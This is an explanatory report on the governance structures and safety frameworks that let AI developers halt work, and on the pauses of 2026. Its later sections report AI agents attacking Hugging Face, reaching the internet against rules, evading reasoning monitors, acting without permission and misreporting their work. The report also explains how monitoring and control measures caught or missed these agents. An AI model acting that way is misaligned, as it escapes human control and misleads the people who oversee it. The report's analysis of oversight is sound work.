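Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies controlled by their founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes such arrangements as common in technology companies, where they protect founders from shareholder pressure. SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in early 2026. SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June left power concentrated with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

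These founders could stop AI work without outside investors' support. Some shareholders might sue, but they couldn't vote in a new board. The founders' voting control also protects them if they want to continue. Directors who ordered a stop against Zuckerberg's wishes could expect him to replace them.

People at two of these companies once had or sought a different legal structure. The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, but the company dropped that status in 2024.

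### What a public purpose changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter. A court will accept their decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it, and struck a balance that some person of sound judgment would have approved.

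That makes a stop much easier to defend, because directors could openly say they had accepted a loss to protect the public, which the Craigslist judge would not allow. But the law protects a decision to continue just as well, since the directors could say they had considered the danger and thought the benefits greater.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's value before its listing at $1.5 trillion, so $2 million was about 0.00013% of the company. Many investors could therefore sue if Anthropic stopped, but the people most likely to object if it didn't stop would be outsiders, who can't sue.

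### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to building AGI first. No other large developer has matched this promise. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger for stopping might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

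OpenAI was promising to leave the race, which would not by itself stop AI development. As in the race models, its withdrawal could reduce competitive pressure on the leader, which in this case would also gain OpenAI's researchers and computers.

OpenAI also left itself a lot of room to decide that the promise did not yet apply. OpenAI itself would judge a rival's values and how close the rival was to AGI, and it planned to work out the details case by case. The promise applies only if the other project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. When three companies are a few months apart and keep overtaking one another, each can honestly believe that it will get there first.

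OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. It also cited a cap on investors' returns, meant to remove the temptation to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it reorganised in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reported that their focus had shifted from that of the Charter, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* noted that they do not mention stepping aside.

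That omission may not release OpenAI from the promise. When Delaware's attorney general reviewed the 2025 reorganisation, she secured a commitment that the business would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. An attorney general could try to hold OpenAI to the clause, but would have trouble proving that such a vague condition had been met.

### Can OpenAI's safety committee stop training?

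OpenAI originally wanted to remove the nonprofit from control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because both supervise charities, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

The OpenAI Foundation owned only about a quarter of the business when the reorganisation finished, but it holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Attorney General Kathy Jennings listed the other terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter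 than the usual one, which is to balance the two.

At OpenAI, the power to halt belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk by measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when a model has passed the tests in OpenAI's own safety framework.

Neither state's terms expressly let the committee stop a training run, but two passages in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI may still give it that power. The first gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment," and training is part of development. The second gives it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. If starting a dangerous training run is such an action, the committee could refuse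 to approve it.

The memorandum also describes this approval right as consistent with the committee's practice before the reorganisation. In September 2024, OpenAI had described that practice as overseeing model launches, with the authority to delay a release. A company lawyer could reasonably argue that the approval right was intended to cover no more than that. The details belong in a contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI had to send to California's attorney general. The published terms clearly give the committee authority over releases, but whether they also give it authority over training is open to argument.

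It is also unclear whether "release" includes letting OpenAI's own staff use a new model. If it doesn't, the committee could keep a model from the public while the company used it to build the next one.

The Foundation can also stop training through the company's board, which has general authority over the business and can cancel a run. If directors refuse, the Foundation can replace them. But when the reorganisation took effect, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this overlap greatly weakens the power to hire and fire. Directors who had approved a training run would have to dismiss themselves for it. The terms required at least one more director who, like Kolter, sits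 only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, which would still leave a large overlap.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) opposed the reorganisation but described the final terms as much better than the original plan, largely because of the safety provisions. Both judgments can be right, since Weissman was describing the nonprofit's past conduct and the statement was assessing its new powers.

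The attorneys general can also monitor OpenAI from outside the company. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco. These powers help stop OpenAI from quietly dismantling its structure, but they don't let an attorney general order a halt because a model looks dangerous.

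The wording of the mission also matters, because directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety issues. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it reorganised. Jennings still described the mission as including the safe development of AGI. Even so, a director who believes a less careful rival will win the race could sincerely conclude that continuing serves the mission better than stopping.

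### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and designed a different structure. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they were handing control of the board to a group of experts with only a limited financial interest in the company's success. This group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

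In practice the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held the seats in early October 2026. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If those six had split evenly over a stop, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote as chief executive. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling its empty seat.

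The trustees cannot order a stop themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them with people who would vote for a stop.

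They would also have to notice the danger. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees in late October were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi wrote that this looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell.

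Anthropic's founders also gained control over most shareholder votes when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that American companies must give investors before listing, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that seven founders jointly hold one Class F share. However many shares the public buys, that share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

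Any four of the seven founders can normally decide how that share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The arrangement starts to end after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Anthropic takes the share back 450 days later, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. The trust keeps its own share and would be far more powerful without the founders.

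### Who can overrule the trust?

The rules for changing the trustees' powers limit how independent the trustees can be. A 2024 blog post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The same blogger had earlier asked whether the trust might be powerless, and found little in the company's charter to answer the question.

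By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let shareholders overrule the trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust's agreement, which was not public. Four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

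Anthropic's S-1 made the arrangement somewhat clearer. The company created Class E shares for employees, which carry votes on a few special matters. According to thezvi, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees might therefore be overruled if they tried to force a stop that both groups opposed, though this would be much less likely if the staff were divided.

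| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Whose interests the directors serve | Who else can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | On safety, only the mission | The Foundation's safety committee, for releases |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share normally decides the rest | A balance of shareholders, people affected and the public benefit | Nobody |
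| Alphabet | In effect, Page and Brin | The company and its shareholders | Nobody |
| Meta | In effect, Zuckerberg | The company and its shareholders | Nobody |
| SpaceX | In effect, Musk | The company and its shareholders | Nobody |

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that safety might cost them money. The company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests," according to The Straits Times. NDTV Profit reported a similar warning that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities in order to pursue its public purpose. These warnings help Anthropic legally because shareholders who bought the stock after reading them would find it harder to claim that a pause surprised them.

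But Anthropic did not tell investors that it planned to stop. By thezvi's reading, the company expects recursive self-improvement to be central to its business and thinks it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also treats pacing as something the whole industry must do together, although it delayed its own next training run the following month. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlighted the company's admission that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. Because this risk was disclosed in writing, the board would find it hard to claim later that nobody foresaw it.

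A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) doubted that the company's stated purpose should comfort investors much. Anthropic used the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its document but gave no assurance that it would achieve that purpose, and ordinary shareholders will have no say in how the founders interpret it.

Contracts add to the pressure to keep going. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which can't be cancelled. thezvi put total computing commitments at about $800 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic would still owe its computing bills if it stopped a training run, and in a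 long halt it could lose some of the money it needs to pay them.

A short halt looks affordable for Anthropic, which had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Even if it had to pay thezvi's larger total evenly over seven years, or about $114 billion a year, that money would cover nearly fourteen months of computing with no revenue. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models during a pause in training. The business would be at risk later, if customers left for better models from companies that had not stopped.

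### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board tested its authority before any of these newer arrangements existed. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole company, and investors had no vote in choosing them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. There were six directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

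On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board and that this had made its job harder, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Several senior researchers left too, including Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

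By Saturday, investors and executives were pressing the board to take Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in communication, not because of malfeasance or anything to do with the company's finances, business or safety practices.

Altman went to the company's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board chose another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

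On Monday, November 20, 2023, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

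Late on Tuesday, less than five days after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a deal for him to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

### What the directors said later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They criticised the old directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary came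 out.

In a podcast interview that May, Toner said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Taylor replied that the investigation had found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal.

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way.

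He also described discussions, during the weekend after the dismissal, about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea, and practical obstacles soon ended it. Nobody is known to have invoked the Charter, but handing OpenAI to a rival with a reputation for caution would have closely resembled what the Charter promised.

### Did the board fail to stop a company?

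Many people took the episode as proof that a board cannot stop a valuable AI company. The directors had clear authority and a mandate to put humanity first, yet their decision lasted less than a week. Employees had a lot of money at stake because a planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI ran on. Together, the employees and Microsoft could have rebuilt most of the company outside the board's control.

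A halt in training would threaten the same interests. If employees believed it would make their shares worthless, they would have the same reason to revolt, and a rival would have the same reason to hire them.

The trouble with this interpretation is that the directors never tried to stop any AI work, whether by cancelling a training run, restricting research or withdrawing a product. Lightcap, Shear and the outside lawyers all denied that safety was the reason for the dismissal. Lightcap and the new board had an interest in reassuring customers, but Shear owed his job to the old board, so his denial is harder to dismiss. The employees were defending a popular chief executive against unexplained accusations. They might have reacted differently if the board had shown them evidence that a particular model was dangerous and asked for three months to fix it.

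Toner's account complicates that defence. A board can decide whether to stop only if management tells it the truth about the risks, so a chief executive who misleads directors about safety processes weakens their ability to order a halt. If she is right, safety was part of the reason the directors stopped trusting their chief executive, even though no particular danger led to his dismissal.

There is strong evidence that this dispute was about candour. It provides little evidence of how staff would respond to a well-explained halt, but it shows that employees can overturn a board's decision when nearly all of them oppose it and somebody offers them a way to continue their work elsewhere. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in The Economist in 2024 that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

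Altman's removal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to reorganise, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. That effort led to the terms with the attorneys general. A safety committee that halted a release today would have firmer legal grounds than the old board and could leave the chief executive in place, but it would still need the staff to go along. If thezvi has read the S-1 correctly, Anthropic employees who opposed the trust might not have to threaten to leave, because they and the founders could outvote it.

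## Have developers stopped when their own rules or fears called for it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily stopped some of their own work in 2026. Each had published a safety framework years earlier that set out when it would have to stop, but only one of the year's stops clearly followed from such a rule. Most of the others came after an accident or were made because people inside the company thought that a model or its safeguards weren't good enough.

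### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, based on laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew more capable. If they were about to reach a new level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause training more powerful models until those safeguards were ready.

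This gave Anthropic a trigger it could test for and a condition for restarting, both much clearer than those in OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival. But the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. A new version in October 2024 added a more likely exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the total risk publicly and urge the US government to act.

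Anthropic is not known to have paused any training under these rules. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the third level of safeguards, so it put them in place and released the model. The prospect of a pause probably helped get the safeguards finished. But because the safeguards were ready, nobody learned whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause if they had been late.

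Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of its safety policy, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. It said it would still delay a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead," as quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

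The race models partly support this argument, because one company's restraint doesn't restrain its rivals. But they also predict that a leader will cut its precautions as its lead shrinks, and Anthropic's new rule allows this. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could nearly always say in good faith that its lead was not significant.

### When must OpenAI, Google and Meta stop?

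The other large developers' frameworks also depend partly on what rivals do.

| Framework | When the company must hold back | What can loosen the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | It halts development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards for that level | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | It does not release a model at a critical capability level until a company body accepts the case that it is safe | Other developers do not adopt similar measures |
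| Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | It stops development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | People could already cause the same harm without Meta's model |

Under its own conditions for the exception, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had really changed the level of risk, then announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

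Google has kept more discretion over whether to stop. In its first framework, published in May 2024, it committed to pausing development or release, or taking other measures, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In 2025 it added that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

Meta's commitment to stop is the plainest of the three, but it can weaken even if Meta doesn't change it. The commitment depends on whether Meta's model uniquely gives people dangerous help, which it no longer does once a competitor's model gives them the same help.

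### The stops of 2026

The table gives only the company under "who decided" because the announcements rarely identify the people who made the decision.

| Date | Activity stopped | Who decided | Stated trigger | What continued | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Release of Mythos | Anthropic | Cyber risk | Work inside the company | About four months | None known |
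| July–August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | METR and Redwood Research studied the attack, not the pause |
| July–August | Cyber tests and riskier training environments for unreleased models | Anthropic | Three incidents disclosed in July | Other training | Several weeks, longer for some | None known |
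| 7 August–3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra, and work on it that lacked new controls | OpenAI | Possible Critical rating for cyber skills | Work that met the controls | Four weeks | OpenAI informed the White House |
| September | Release of a Muse model | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Not stated | Not stated | None known |
| 20 September–1 October | Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | Work with less capable models | 11 days | None known |
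| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Failure to stay reliably within its instructions | Work on later models | Permanent | None known |
| November–January | Pre-training of the next model | Anthropic | No incident; higher safety standards | Smaller-scale work and sales | At least six weeks | Mentioned in its prospectus |
| From November | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Weak detection of misuse | Sale of existing models | Until detection improves | None known |
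| From November | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Anthropic | Completion of any such model | Safety, security and alignment work | 14 days per model | None known |

### OpenAI's missed warnings and summer pause

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had noticed warning signs in late May, when it found forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so the company rebuilt the service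 and restarted the tests. The attack followed within days, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI had the authority to stop those tests in May, but the people in charge didn't have the information they needed. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover the tests. The company later calculated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

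After discovering the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and halted some uses of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment." That wording would not cover a research model like the one behind the attack, though OpenAI had dealt with that model separately. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and testing continued while the company's largest planned runs stayed on hold.

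None of this depended on a test score in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyber skills. A model qualifies if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI let Astra work continue where it met stricter security rules and paused a significant number of other tasks until they did too. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments.

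OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. By then, the large training run had been going again for six days. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) cites new safety and security requirements to justify the restart, and test results to justify the release. In tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

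OpenAI had written a rule in advance and slowed work when its trigger was met, which is better than ignoring the rule. But the company was specifying the safeguards for a Critical model while it already had one, and it then decided that it had met its own requirements. The test results also looked less reassuring later in the month, when Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Astra's clean result in one artificial test evidently did not mean it would behave as well in another.

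### Eleven days in September

On 3 September, Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling if it wasn't confident enough in a model's safety, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A test of that commitment came on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be training offline got onto the internet and used a public chatbot.

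The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this was a top-priority alert, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. This halt was much broader than the one in the summer. During it, the company had teams of its own agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and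 decided to train frontier models without any internet access.

OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding did not rule out a more difficult route. The pause still had concrete results, because OpenAI had looked for a particular fault, found many examples and changed how it trained its models.

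### Why did GPT-6.1 Astra stay on the shelf?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was not the agent that got online in September, and the company shelved it for a different reason. Beaumont reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the decision followed concerns from OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It was more persistent than earlier models, but in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission or failed to report accurately what it had done.

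This restraint was unusually costly because the product was nearly ready and many customers might have tolerated its fault. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

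It is hard to tell how far OpenAI had corrected the fault. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reviewed the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. These comparisons were with the last version OpenAI had released, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a large improvement on the shelved model. But OpenAI had just withheld that model partly for poor reporting, and the reporting problem in GPT-6.2 Astra was similar.

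In the same system card, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in response. Its framework doesn't require it to halt development over self-improvement until a model reaches the "Critical" level, so the rule that might stop recursive self-improvement remained unused.

### Anthropic's stops, with and without an incident

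Anthropic's models also got into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. The company disclosed three such incidents in July and then stopped outside testers from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also briefly paused its own cyber tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI.

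Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported at the end of August that the company had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new monitoring system. These environments are sets of tasks on which a model practises, and some are riskier because they give the model more freedom or reward it for breaking into things. Most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* pointed out that the company gave no date for allowing outside cyber tests again.

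Anthropic admitted in its assessment of the incidents that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." This is a serious problem for any safety framework that relies on tests to trigger a stop. At both companies that summer, an actual break-in led to the pause in training.

Anthropic's autumn delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer postponing training out of caution alone. The company had raised its standards for protecting its new model's weights and aligning the model's behaviour, and it postponed pre-training to give itself time to meet them. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work.

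No published threshold required the delay, and Anthropic's policy no longer contained a promise to pause, so the company could reverse its decision without breaking its own rules.

Anthropic was also selective about what it stopped. It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, but Tech Trenches listed the products it had released shortly before: Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The 14-day wait before Anthropic can use a new model to help improve later ones does not apply to alignment, security and safety research. Those exemptions make sense, since stopping that research would defeat the purpose, but the boundary is hard to police, and Anthropic itself decides which kind of work it is doing. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research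 assistant.

### Google kept going

Google is not known to have paused any training in these months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic's plans, counted four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quoted Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement." Google may have delayed work without announcing it, but its releases gave competitors no reason to think so.

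In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay in releasing a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay doesn't show whether Meta also stopped training the model or using it internally.

### Did any board order a stop?

There is no public sign that a board ordered any of these stops. OpenAI's three posts about its summer pauses do not mention the company's board or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Executives and senior staff, such as Jain at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic, explained the decisions in public. OpenAI expects the researchers and engineers on call to pause a run after a serious alert. In August it was still writing clearer rules about who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it.

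Directors may have approved some of these decisions in private. Under OpenAI's framework, the board can reverse management's decisions on safeguards, and the Foundation's committee has clear authority over releases, so either could have objected to releasing Astra. The clearest case of a board's involvement was at Anthropic, where a rule was loosened. The company's policy had required its directors to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so they presumably approved the version that dropped the promise to pause.

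An executive who wants to stop avoids most of the trouble OpenAI's old board had in 2023. Staff are less likely to revolt when their own managers explain the danger and the work will resume in a few weeks. But this means 2026 provides no evidence about the harder case, in which a board wants to stop and the chief executive doesn't.

### Can anyone outside see a pause?

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 of 26 October that it had recently delayed pre-training of a new frontier model "for more than a month." A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The blog Tech Trenches acknowledged this disclosure but dismissed the delay as "a pause you cannot see." That is largely correct, because an outsider can't tell how much of the delay was for safety. A company whose chips arrived late, or whose engineers needed more time to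 prepare a run, could give the same explanation.

OpenAI's September pause is a better example of the problem. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For about three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements could have believed that its most capable models were still on hold. A rival holding back only because OpenAI had stopped would have been acting on outdated information for twice as long as the pause lasted.

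The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. After restarting, OpenAI published some of its reasons, which outsiders could examine. Anthropic did not publish a measure of the progress that would end its delay. thezvi agreed with Amodei that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and was equally doubtful that tests and audits could achieve much without consequences for failing them.

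### What the stops cost

The companies' own accounts suggest that some of the pauses required substantial sacrifices, which is evidence that those pauses were not only for show. Amodei wrote in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work from early April. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

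These figures come from companies that want credit for their restraint, and nobody outside has audited them. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the pre-training delay. But Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Delaying pre-training also hurts a company mainly months later, when its next model would have been ready, so nobody could measure the damage in November.

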